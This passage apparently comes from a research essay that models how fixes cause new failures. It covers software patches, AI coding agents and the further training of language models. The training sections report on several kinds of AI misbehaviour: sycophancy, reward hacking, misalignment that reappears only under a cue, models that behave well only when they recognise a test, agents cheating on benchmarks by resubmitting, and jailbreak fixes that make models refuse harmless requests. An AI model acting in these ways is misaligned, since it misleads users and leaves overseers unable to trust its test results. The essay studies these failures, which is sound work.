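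New findings also came in clusters. If they followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.28, about 0.3% of remediations would introduce three or more, but 2.5% did. Some of this clustering must come from differences between tasks and models.

All these failures are visible, since the scanners found them. The scanners miss logic errors and problems that appear only when a program runs, and Surikov did not test whether the rewritten programs still worked as intended. A minor warning also counts the same as a flaw that would let an attacker read a whole database. The results therefore describe visible offspring of visible failures, with both levels of severity merged.

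### Security flaws from ordinary fixes

In the Debian change, a fix for harmless warnings led to guessable keys, which is a transition from a minor visible failure to a catastrophic hidden one. The matrix entry for that transition should be very small, so measuring it takes many fixes. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from Python projects on GitHub with the developers' solutions. They gave Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, about 21,000 issues and the files that needed changing, then compared its patches with the developers'.

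Three scanners checked the code before and after each patch. A vulnerability counted only if at least two scanners reported new problems in the same file and a researcher then confirmed it by hand. Llama's patches introduced 135 such vulnerabilities, or 0.63 per 100 patches, and the developers' patches introduced 12, or 0.06 per 100.

One issue was a request to improve how a program protected stored passwords. Llama's patch added a check based on MD5, an old method that makes passwords much easier to guess by brute force if the stored data leak. Sajadi and colleagues point out that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal such vulnerabilities, because they check only whether the program works.

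Even such small rates matter over a long series of fixes. Suppose, for illustration, that every vulnerability is a catastrophic failure, that each fix also causes 0.2 minor failures on average, and that the numbers of new failures follow Poisson distributions. A backlog of 100 minor failures then has about a 7% chance of leading to a catastrophic failure at the developers' rate and about a 55% chance at Llama's rate.

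The comparison between Llama and the developers depends heavily on the filter. The scanners raised 1,440 alerts about Llama's patches and 1,398 about the developers'. The developers' total may contain an error, because it is larger than the sum of the paper's counts for the three scanners. The ratio became 11 to 1 only after the vote and the manual inspection. A strict filter removes false alarms, but it also removes real vulnerabilities that only one scanner can recognise, so both rates are probably too low.

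Sajadi and colleagues also examined a smaller set of 2,294 issues, for which they had patches from more systems. GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, introduced three vulnerabilities, and the developers introduced two. Four *agents*, programs in which a language model searches the code, edits it and runs commands by itself, each introduced between two and 44. The agents' models that the paper names date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

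Clustering also makes a large difference for OpenHands, the agent with 44 vulnerabilities. They came from patches for 11 issues, and three of those issues accounted for 35. For one of those three, the agent produced a change more than 500,000 lines long. If the 44 had been spread independently over the 2,294 patches, 100 patches would have had an 85% chance of containing at least one. With the actual clustering, the chance is about 38%.

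Vulnerable patches tended to change more files, and most of Llama's vulnerable patches came from bug reports that lacked a code example, a description of the correct behaviour or the steps to reproduce the bug. The quality of a bug report, as well as severity and detectability, may therefore affect the new failures a fix causes.

### Broken tests

An easy way to detect new failures is to look for tests that passed before a fix and fail afterwards. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave four coding agents 404 bugs that each required changes in at least two places. The agents could run the projects' tests while they worked. The researchers then compared the number of failing tests before and after the repair.

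| Agent and model | Bugs repaired completely | Repairs that left more failing tests | Largest increase in failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | 1.7% | 80 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | 2.5% | 47 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-coder-flash | 27.0% | 10.4% | 543 |
| Gemini-cli, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 11.3% | 488 |

The agents that fixed the most bugs also did the least damage. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, and their repairs may be safer.

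Claude Code's repairs more often left a bug in place than caused a net increase in failures. Of its 404 repairs, 23 left the number of failing tests unchanged and seven raised it. Because these are net changes, a repair that fixes three tests and breaks one counts as an improvement, so the share of repairs with new failures could be higher than the table indicates. The results also exclude patches that did not compile, which affected 25 of Gemini-cli's repairs and none of Claude Code's.

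Repairs also succeeded less often, and r was therefore higher, when the necessary changes were scattered. Codex repaired 92% of the bugs that required changes within one method or class and 73% of those that required changes across unrelated parts of the program. Claude Code repaired 100% and 87%, respectively.

A rise of 543 failing tests may reflect fewer than 543 new failures in the branching model's sense, because one defect in a widely used function can break every test that calls it. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on 100 issues using consumer hardware. The model produced 86 patches, which broke 562 tests, or 6.5 per patch. Counting each broken test as an offspring would put repair far above the threshold, but two patches account for 402 of the broken tests, because each broke every test that had passed before, and 60 of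 the 86 patches broke none.

The number of patches that broke at least one test, 26 of 86 (30.2%), is closer to the kind of input the model requires. For the mean number of new failures per patch to reach 1, these 26 patches would have to contain an average of more than three separate defects each.

Alonso and colleagues then gave the model a list of the tests related to each file so that it could check its work. The number of broken tests fell from 562 to 155, but the share of patches that broke something, about a third (25 of 74), did not fall. They regard the number of broken tests as the better measure because a patch that breaks 322 tests is much worse than one that breaks a single test. This is a reasonable way to measure harm, but the share of patches matters more for convergence, and the list made no clear difference to that share.

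General advice made matters worse. When the researchers told the model to write tests first, without naming the tests at risk, it broke 799.

### Which entries the measurements cover

The measured rates differ by the type of the parent failure, most clearly between concurrency and memory bugs. Most of the rates are well below one new failure per fix. This suggests that row totals are below 1, and so that repair ends, for failures that researchers could observe and that were fixed one at a time. The measurements cannot rule out a larger row total for failures found late, because nobody has tracked the fixes of those failures separately.

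None of these studies provides a full matrix by severity and detectability. Yin and colleagues report how severe the offspring were, but they group the parent failures by cause, not severity. Sajadi and colleagues come close to measuring one entry, the rate of offspring that are both dangerous and hidden from ordinary tests, but the issues they started from range from feature requests to serious bugs. The table lists the main rates and the type of failure each fix was meant to remove. Rates measured by different methods are not directly comparable.

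| Study | Parent type | Offspring type | Rate | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, AspectJ and Rhino databases | All reported bugs | Failed fixes and new bugs | Up to 9% of all bugs | Bugs that nobody traced to a fix |
| Yin and colleagues | Bugs in released operating systems | Incorrect fixes that affected users | 14.8–24.4% of fixes | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
| Yin and colleagues | Concurrency bugs | Incorrect fixes | 39% of fixes | Number of failures per incorrect fix |
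| Xiao and colleagues | Reported Linux regressions | Reported Linux regressions | 3.9% of fixes | Unreported and untraced bugs |
| Wu | Linux kernel bugs | Incorrect patches, some with new security flaws | About 6% of patches | Split between survivors and new failures |
| Liu and colleagues, citing earlier work | Security flaws | Incomplete fixes | 12% of fixes | Severity of what remains |
| Surikov | Scanner and review findings in AI-written programs | New types of scanner finding | 0.27–0.28 per remediation, about 0.2 per original scanner finding | Severity, and anything the scanners miss |
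| Sajadi and colleagues | GitHub issues | Confirmed vulnerabilities | 0.06 per 100 developers' patches, 0.63 per 100 of Llama's | Vulnerabilities that fewer than two scanners recognise |
| Nashid and colleagues | Bugs that need changes in several places | Net increase in failing tests | 1.7–11.3% of repairs | New failures offset by repaired tests |
| Alonso and colleagues | GitHub issues | At least one newly broken test | 30.2% of patches | Failures without a test, and the number of defects per patch |

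## Fixes made by training AI models

When an AI model behaves badly, its developers usually train it further. A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. A code patch changes a few identifiable lines, whereas training can change every weight and so alter behaviours that the developers didn't mean to change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

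On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company wanted to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory and newer data. But the update also made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

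One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so using the ratings was a reasonable way to reduce failures, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

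The new failure was hidden from the checks used before the launch. The update did well in offline tests, the small group of users who tried it liked it, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The problem became obvious after two days of real use. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

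A rollback is an unusually safe fix because developers already know the version they are restoring. It brings back that version's failures, including any the update had fixed, but no unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, which should make similar failures visible in future.

It is less clear whether the failure was minor. Flattery about a poem does little harm, but OpenAI raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the incident, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At a hypothetical rate of one user in a million, the model's advice would do irreparable harm to 500 people each week.

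### Can trained behaviours be counted?

The branching model assumes separate failures, each with an identifiable parent, and critics can object that training doesn't produce failures like this. Several changes combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic, whereas more than nine in ten of the traced Linux regressions each came from a single change. Sycophancy could also count as one failure, or as a separate failure for each topic on which the model flatters people. Because sycophancy is a matter of degree, a fix may reduce it without eliminating it, as when a model gives in to users on 70% of questions before the fix and 40% afterwards.

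Experiments with *steering* support this objection. Researchers steer a model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it runs, which strengthens or weakens one behaviour without training. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering one model toward shorter answers made it more vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusal of harmful requests. Correcting the steering pattern removed this side effect and kept the answers short. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias, and that side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so an entry estimated for one model may be wrong for another.

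Developers can answer this objection by comparing the whole model before and after each fix, which doesn't require tracing each failure to its cause. They first list the failure classes, with a test for each and a limit above which the class counts as a failure. After each fix, they repeat all the tests. Suppose they make 40 fixes for sycophancy. Sycophancy stays above its limit after eight of them, and six push jailbreaks from below their limit to above it. Then r for sycophancy is 8/40, or 0.2, and the entry a for new jailbreak failures is 6/40, or 0.15. The parent in the branching model is now a training run, which developers can identify and repeat.

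Setting limits makes trained behaviours countable, but the limits are conventions, and moving one changes the matrix. Training can also remove failures it was not aimed at. The matrix cannot record this benefit because the number of offspring is never negative, and a model of repair that leaves it out will underestimate how much repair helps.

### Sycophancy and stubbornness

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures two failures in four open-weight models. Each model answered questions from four datasets, and a user then challenged its answers. If the first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one without giving a reason, and the model failed if it gave in. If the first answer was wrong, the user supplied evidence for the right one, and the model failed if it did not correct itself. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B gave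 up an average of 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given a reference note.

The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse responses. On fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure cut its rate of giving in by 32.9 percentage points. But its rate of correcting wrong answers also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion. The model had learned to keep its answers whether or not the user had a good reason to object.

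Training the models to accept evidence often had the opposite side effect. The table shows counts of the results across all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

| Aim of the training | Combinations in which it worked | Of these, the other failure got worse in | New failures per successful fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist unsupported pressure | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Accept evidence | 13 | 7 | 0.54 |

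In the last column, any worsening counts as a new failure, even a drop of one or two points. If only drops of at least ten points count, the first entry falls from 0.75 to 0.42.

Fixing either failure can cause the other, so the two form a loop like the one between minor and catastrophic failures in system A. Each time around the loop, one failure leads to an average of 0.75 × 0.54, or about 0.4, failures of the same type. A developer who alternated between the two fixes could therefore expect to eliminate both failures eventually, provided that later rounds went like the first and no third failure appeared. The data cannot confirm either assumption, because each figure comes from a single round of training.

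Even after training for both aims at once, the two abilities failed to improve together in seven of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues also found that the parts of the network that drive the two behaviours overlap substantially. So the failures are not separate inside the model, as the critics suspect, but tests can still measure each one.

A fix can also strengthen the failure it is meant to remove. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself across repeated attempts or differently worded prompts. Africa and Mani deliberately gave each of 108 models one of four failures, applied the methods and measured the same failure again. Two of the methods reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, in 80% of runs. However, every method increased sycophancy in most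 runs, with rates from 58% to 88%.

The proposed explanation is that pressure to be consistent removes occasional behaviours and reinforces stable ones. These measurements belong on the diagonal of the matrix. They also reveal a gap in the model, because r does not distinguish a failure that comes back worse from one that merely survives.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

The clearest cases of visible failures becoming hidden come from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The trained model also lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

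Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested ways to prevent or repair this failure. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Misaligned answers to eight standard questions almost disappeared, but some came back when the instructions asked for the answer as Python text, which resembled the original training data. The table compares this repair with two preventive measures, which change the training data before the failure appears.

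| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training on good conversations | GPT-4o | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Diluting the data to 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Diluting the data to 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Presenting the insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

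The later training left the fewest misaligned answers, but those that remain are hard to find. Even a tester who guessed the right cue would have to read about 240 answers, on average, to see a misaligned one. Most testers would not guess the cue, since they would have to know which part of the training data caused the misalignment.

In the branching model, such a failure remains after its fix but moves to a different class. Even before the later training, models trained on insecure code misbehave more often when a prompt resembles that code. In the original research, the rate for GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65%. The later training removed nearly all the misbehaviour that ordinary tests could detect but left some that appears only with a cue. This remainder therefore counts toward the entry for visible failures that lead to hidden ones.

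In some cases the hidden failure is stronger than the visible one was. With *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, to keep the model from adopting it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on training data that led GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers to questions that asked for a particular format. After inoculation, seven of ten models made this claim in at most 1% of answers. Restoring the training instruction brought the rate close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the claim back in some models.

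In larger-scale work from 2025, summarised by Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned reward hacking in a realistic training process and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training based on human feedback removed the misalignment from tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on *agentic* tests, in which the model carries out tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues could still detect the failure because they ran both kinds of test, whereas a developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem solved.

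Inoculation prompting worked better in their experiments, reducing misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues offer some reasons for the difference. In their experiments, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the original cue 11.6% of the time when trained on its own outputs and 21.6% when trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The choice of method can therefore reduce this entry of the matrix considerably, although neither change brought it to zero.

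Optimising a model against a monitor that is meant to catch its failures can also make those failures harder to see.

### Ten failures, all reduced

Further training can also be an effective fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to fix ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks.

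All ten failures became less common, even on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects on mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's result, so small losses could pass. For jailbreaks, they also tested whether the model still answered harmless requests. In one set of jailbreak experiments, the agents trained and scored 453 methods, and 48 failed a check, so about 11% of the attempted fixes had a detected side effect.

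Fixes that made models refuse harmless requests often looked like the best ones, because a model that refuses nearly everything also refuses jailbreaks. On one benchmark, methods that failed the check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

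Each of these agents worked toward a single benchmark, and almost none of their progress carried over to other jailbreak tests. The same happened with *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing. A method that closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark closed 2.0% on a second and made the model worse on a third. A developer with only the first benchmark would record the failure as fixed and not see that it remained. In the main experiments, agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, which made this less likely.

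The tests for each repair covered the target failure and general ability, so they give no estimate for most other entries in its row. A further experiment came closer to measuring a whole row. Because fixing one failure can worsen another, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse, led to more refusals of harmless questions, or increased *evaluation awareness*, the model's tendency to recognise a test. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its failures have moved from the visible class to the hidden one.

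After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

Trying many fixes and keeping the best is an effective way to avoid side effects, but only the ones that somebody measures. Suppose each candidate fix has a 0.3 probability of causing a visible failure and, independently, a 0.1 probability of causing a hidden one. If developers discard every candidate that causes a visible failure, one in ten of the fixes they release will still cause a hidden one. This process causes fewer new failures than ordinary repair, but all of them are hidden.

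*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a similar problem in the research itself. Work by AI agents could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave developers wrongly confident. The argument is about tasks whose results are hard to judge, and Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks partly to avoid this difficulty. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so later training might bring the failures back.

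### Side effects that nobody listed

A before-and-after comparison can detect only the classes of failure on its list. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no list. The original and changed models respond to the same prompts, and another language model describes how their responses differ. To test each description, a separate model uses it to guess which of the two models wrote a response that wasn't used to write the description. The researchers keep the descriptions that make these guesses reliably better than chance.

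One test of the method used a version of Llama 3 8B in which ten facts had been changed by editing the weights directly. A standard yes-or-no personality questionnaire showed almost no change. But in free responses, the edited model kept drifting to politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edited facts concerned the capital of Albania. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. An average of 41 out of 135 descriptions passed the test on one set of prompts, but many of them overlapped, so they do not amount to 41 new failures.

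The results still depend on the choice of prompts. The method found no differences on the personality prompts for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about particular people and things, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed, because the model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare failures and those that only an adversary would provoke. These could easily include misbehaviour that needs an unusual cue.

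### Direction and size

Several remedies turned visible failures into hidden ones in several models, so the direction of this change is fairly well established, but its size is not. The share of misaligned answers that remained ranged from a fraction of a percent to most of the original effect, depending on the model, the remedy and the test. These figures are rates of misbehaviour, not numbers of failures per fix, and converting them to numbers requires a threshold above which misaligned answers to a cue count as a failure. The later training of GPT-4o left no hidden failure with a threshold of 1%, but one with a threshold of 0.1%.

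There is less evidence that narrow fixes cause broad failures. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad data causes broad failures, but that training isn't an attempt to fix anything. Editing ten facts is a closer match, because the developers wanted a small correction and got changes in the model's politics and ethics. These experiments didn't measure how much harm the new failures would do, so they provide no estimate for the step from minor to catastrophic failures.

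The entries we can estimate are all below 1, from about 0.11 for jailbreak repairs that damaged other abilities to 0.75 for training against sycophancy that made models stubborn. However, each entry covers only part of a row. With ten classes of failure, a fix that always removes its target still has a row total of about 1 if it causes each of the other nine failures with probability 0.11. The joint repair of Claude Opus 4.8 is the best sign that totals can be much smaller, because the winning method made none of the ten failures significantly worse. But that method was the best of more than 50 attempts, and a typical attempt may have done more damage.

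## Estimating the matrix and choosing which entries to reduce

Published rates cover only scattered entries of M and come from other people's systems, so a team that wants to know whether its repairs will end has to estimate M from its own records. Those records omit failures that nobody has found, and the team may have almost no data on the entry that affects ρ most.

### The basic estimate

Each entry of M is a mean, so the natural estimate is a ratio:

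estimated M_ij = (type-j failures traced to fixes of type-i failures) / (number of type-i failures)

Suppose a team has found, fixed and followed up 400 minor failures and 20 catastrophic ones. It traces 240 minor and 20 catastrophic failures to the fixes of minor ones, and 60 minor and 18 catastrophic failures to the fixes of catastrophic ones. Dividing by the number of fixed failures of each type gives the estimated rows (0.6, 0.05) and (3, 0.9). These illustrative counts reproduce system A, whose backlog shrinks at first and then grows without limit. The team leaves failures still waiting for repair out of the denominators, because they have not yet had a chance to cause offspring.

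The denominator should include failures that never get a fix, because M_ij counts offspring per failure, not per fix.

### Tracing a failure to a fix

For each later failure, the team must find out which change caused it and whether that change was a fix. The most direct method is bisection. Developers run a version from the middle of the project's history, check whether it fails the same way, and keep halving the range until they reach the first bad commit. This requires old versions that still run and a failure that developers can reproduce.

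For thousands of old bugs, researchers use a less laborious method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. SZZ first identifies the commits that fixed bugs. For each line that a fix removed or changed, it finds the commit that last wrote the line, then discards most candidates more recent than the bug report. To fill in M, the team also has to check whether each remaining commit was itself a fix and, if so, for what type of failure.

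Since October 2013, Linux developers have labelled their fixes with the commit that caused the bug, which makes it possible to test SZZ on a large scale. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared the method with these labels for 76,046 fixes. The basic version found 58% of the true causes, and only 42% of the commits it identified were true causes.

The method misses some causes because about 17% of the fixes only add lines, such as a missing check, so there is no old line to look up. In another 7%, the cause is in a different file. For example, one developer changed a constant that several files shared but forgot to update one of them, and the later fix changed only that file. The method also flags too many commits, averaging 1.76 per traceable fix, although 96% of the fixes have a single true cause.

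Missed causes make the entries of M too small, while false ones can make them too large. Suppose that fixes caused 100 of 1,000 bugs, and that one in ten wrongly blamed commits is a fix. At the rates Lyu and colleagues measured, basic SZZ would find 58 of the 100 true links. It would also wrongly blame about 850 commits, including 85 fixes, so the team would count 143 offspring. A stricter version, which keeps only the most recent candidate, would find 45 true links and add about 34 false ones, for a total of 79. With the same records, the team's estimate of M could therefore be 43% too large or 21% too small, depending on the version used.

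A team can correct for this by checking a random sample by hand. It then subtracts the estimated number of false links from its count and divides the result by the share of true links that the method finds. In the first case, this gives (143 − 85)/0.58, or 100.

SZZ also looks for the commit that introduced the faulty code, which may not be the one that caused the failure. In a case like Fragnesia, where a patch activated an old defect, SZZ may identify the commit that introduced the defect years earlier, while bisection would find the patch. Even developers' labels are imperfect. When Lyu and colleagues checked 383 of them by hand, 81% clearly identified the cause, and in 2% a change elsewhere had brought out the bug.

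Tracing has recently become much more accurate. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, gave an AI agent the fix and the history of the affected files. The agent picks out short pieces of text from the fix, searches the earlier commits for them and reads the matches. On a sample of Linux fixes, its F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the best method of 2025 and 0.54 for the original SZZ. The F1 score combines the share of causes found with the share of blamed commits that are correct. Accuracy still depends on the project, since an earlier version of the agent scored 0.77 on Linux but 0.60 on Apache Software Foundation projects. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSZZ*, report that their agent found up to four times as many causes in other files as earlier methods.

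### Offspring that nobody has found yet

A fix made last month may have caused hidden failures that will take years to find. Until then, the fix looks clean. If people find a share F(t) of type-j failures within time t, a better estimate of the offspring per fix is

(type-j offspring found so far) / (F(t₁) + F(t₂) + …)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the ages of the fixes. The denominator counts each fix only to the extent that its offspring have had time to appear.

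Suppose that hidden failures take an average of 24 months to find, at a constant rate. People find 63% of them within 24 months and 22% within six. A team with 100 fixes that are 24 months old and 100 that are six months old therefore has the equivalent of about 85 fully observed fixes. If it has found ten hidden offspring, the corrected estimate is about 0.12 per fix, while dividing by 200 gives 0.05. Without the correction, the recent fixes would also look nearly three times as safe as the old ones, and a manager could mistake this for an improvement.

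Of the 100 chains that Xiao and colleagues found in the Linux data, 68 had bugs spread over more than one major version. A count that stopped at the end of each version would therefore have missed at least one link in each of those 68 chains.

### Severity judged after the event

People often judge a failure's severity by what it did, so a team may record a catastrophic failure as minor if they find it before anything triggers it. If half of catastrophic failures are misclassified this way, an entry of 0.05 for catastrophic offspring is estimated as 0.025, although the fixes are no safer. The misclassified failures also count as parents in the minor row, and because they have more offspring, they raise that row's average.

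Tracing can push the estimate the other way. After losing a customer's data, engineers will search the history until they find the responsible change, but few would do this for a misspelt label. The team may therefore trace nearly all catastrophic offspring but only some minor ones.

Both problems become smaller if someone who does not know the outcome rates each failure by the worst harm it could plausibly have caused. The team should also trace a random sample of each type of failure with equal effort.

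### When no catastrophic offspring appear

An entry can be important even if the team has never seen an example of it. Suppose that fixes of minor failures cause catastrophic ones independently, at a mean rate of c per fix. The probability of seeing none in n fixes is e^(−cn). This drops to 5% when cn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If a team sees none in n fixes, the 95% upper bound on c is therefore

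c ≤ 3/n

If 100 fixes produce no catastrophic offspring, the estimated rate is 0, but rates up to 0.03 per fix remain plausible. A single catastrophic offspring in n fixes raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n. Sajadi and colleagues measured 0.06 confirmed vulnerabilities per 100 developer patches to Python projects. To show that its own rate is no higher, a team would need 5,000 fixes with no confirmed vulnerabilities.

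The bound assumes that the team would have noticed any catastrophic offspring. If the team would have found only half of them by now, the bound doubles to 6/n. Clustering also weakens the evidence. If catastrophic failures always occur in groups of three, the 3/n bound applies to the share of fixes that cause such a group, and the mean number of catastrophic failures per fix could be as high as 9/n.

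### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from a first catch, releasing them and counting the marks in a second catch. This method, *capture–recapture*, also works for failures if two people search the same system independently. If they find n₁ and n₂ failures, and m of these are the same, the second person has found a share m/n₁ of the first person's failures. Assuming that this person found the same share of all failures, the total is about

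n₁n₂/m

For example, if two reviewers find 40 and 30 failures, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 58, which leaves an estimated 42 unseen.

The estimate is too low if some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 200 failures, and each reviewer finds half of the first 100 and 5% of the second 100. Each would find about 55, with about 25 in common, so the estimated total would be about 120. If the reviewers look for different things, they find too few failures in common and the estimate is too high.

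Both problems appear in *PROBE*, a comparison of AI agents with human maintainers by Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026). They took copies of 20 open-source projects from 1 January 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs that were already present and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Coding agents built on ten models searched the copies, a few files at a time, and a language model judged whether their findings matched the bugs the maintainers had fixed.

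The best agent found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. No more than 8.1% of any agent's findings were among those bugs, but a panel of models, checked against a human reviewer, judged about 85% of a sample of the findings to be real bugs. Agents reported wrong arithmetic or comparisons more often than maintainers fixed them (19% of findings against 10% of fixes), and reported failures to handle a supported kind of input less often (8% against 18%).

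Applying the capture–recapture formula to these results gives very different totals depending on which finders are compared. Runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, averaged about 2,640 distinct findings, and two runs had 57% in common. This gives an estimated total of about 4,600, but ten runs together produced 7,472. About 89% of a run's findings, or 2,350, were real, and Luna found 7.6% of the maintainers' bugs, so comparing Luna with the maintainers gives an estimated total of about 31,000. The estimates differ because runs of the same agent tend to find the same bugs, while agents and maintainers tend to find different ones.

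Paina and colleagues also fitted models to the repeated runs and rejected those that assumed a finite number of possible findings. The last five of Luna's ten runs still produced nearly 1,800 new findings. Since a program has a finite number of bugs, they conclude that if this pattern continued, more and more of the new findings would have to be false alarms.

Paina and colleagues used the timing of fixes to estimate how many bugs maintainers would eventually fix. As the old bugs run out, they should make up a smaller share of each project's later repairs. The team fitted three curves to 2,445 of the bugs and measured time by the number of fixing commits, so that a month with few fixes would not look like a shortage of bugs.

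| Old bugs fixed in total | Exponential curve | Weibull curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 5,195 | 5,326 | 5,884 |
| Within 10 years | 7,197 | 7,471 | 9,389 |
| Eventually | 13,030 | 15,089 | 747,859 |

All these totals include the bugs that maintainers had already fixed. Subtracting those leaves between about 2,800 and 3,400 more to fix within five years of the starting date, and between 4,800 and 6,900 within ten. The eventual totals differ by a factor of 57, although the curves are similar over the 18 months of data. The lognormal curve, which gives the largest total, also best predicted the second half of the fixes from the first. Paina and colleagues conclude that their data do not put a finite upper limit on the total.

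These figures show how uncertain F(t) can be. Maintainers fixed an estimated 26% to 34% of their ten-year total in the first 18 months. If the offspring of fixes were discovered at the same pace, a team with 18 months of follow-up would have to multiply its counts by three or four.

An unknown number of hidden failures makes the residual stock uncertain, but a team may still be able to show that repair will end. Better detection never lowers ρ, so setting d to 1 gives the highest possible ρ for fixes of the same quality. If that value is below 1, repair ends however many failures remain unseen.

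### How strongly each entry affects ρ

The sensitivity of ρ to an entry is the change in ρ per unit of change in that entry. It depends on the two eigenvectors of M. The left eigenvector v gives the long-run mix of types, and the right eigenvector u gives the relative number of later failures that each type leads to. Suppose that M changes by a small amount ΔM, and that ρ and u change by Δρ and Δu as a result. Ignoring products of small changes, the equation Mu = ρu becomes

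(ΔM)u + M(Δu) = (Δρ)u + ρ(Δu)

Multiplying by v on the left makes the second term on each side equal, because vM = ρv. These terms cancel, leaving

Δρ = v(ΔM)u / (v·u)

where v·u is the sum of the products v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … If only M_ij changes, the sensitivity is therefore

vᵢuⱼ / (v·u)

An entry has a large effect if the parent type is common and the offspring type leads to many later failures. In system A, v is (0.841, 0.159), u is (1, 11.3) and v·u is 2.63.

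| Entry of system A (illustrative) | Value | Sensitivity | ρ after a 10% cut | Value at which ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor to minor | 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.147 | None |
| Minor to catastrophic | 0.05 | 3.61 | 1.147 | 0.0133 |
| Catastrophic to minor | 3 | 0.06 | 1.147 | 0.8 |
| Catastrophic to catastrophic | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.106 | 0.625 |

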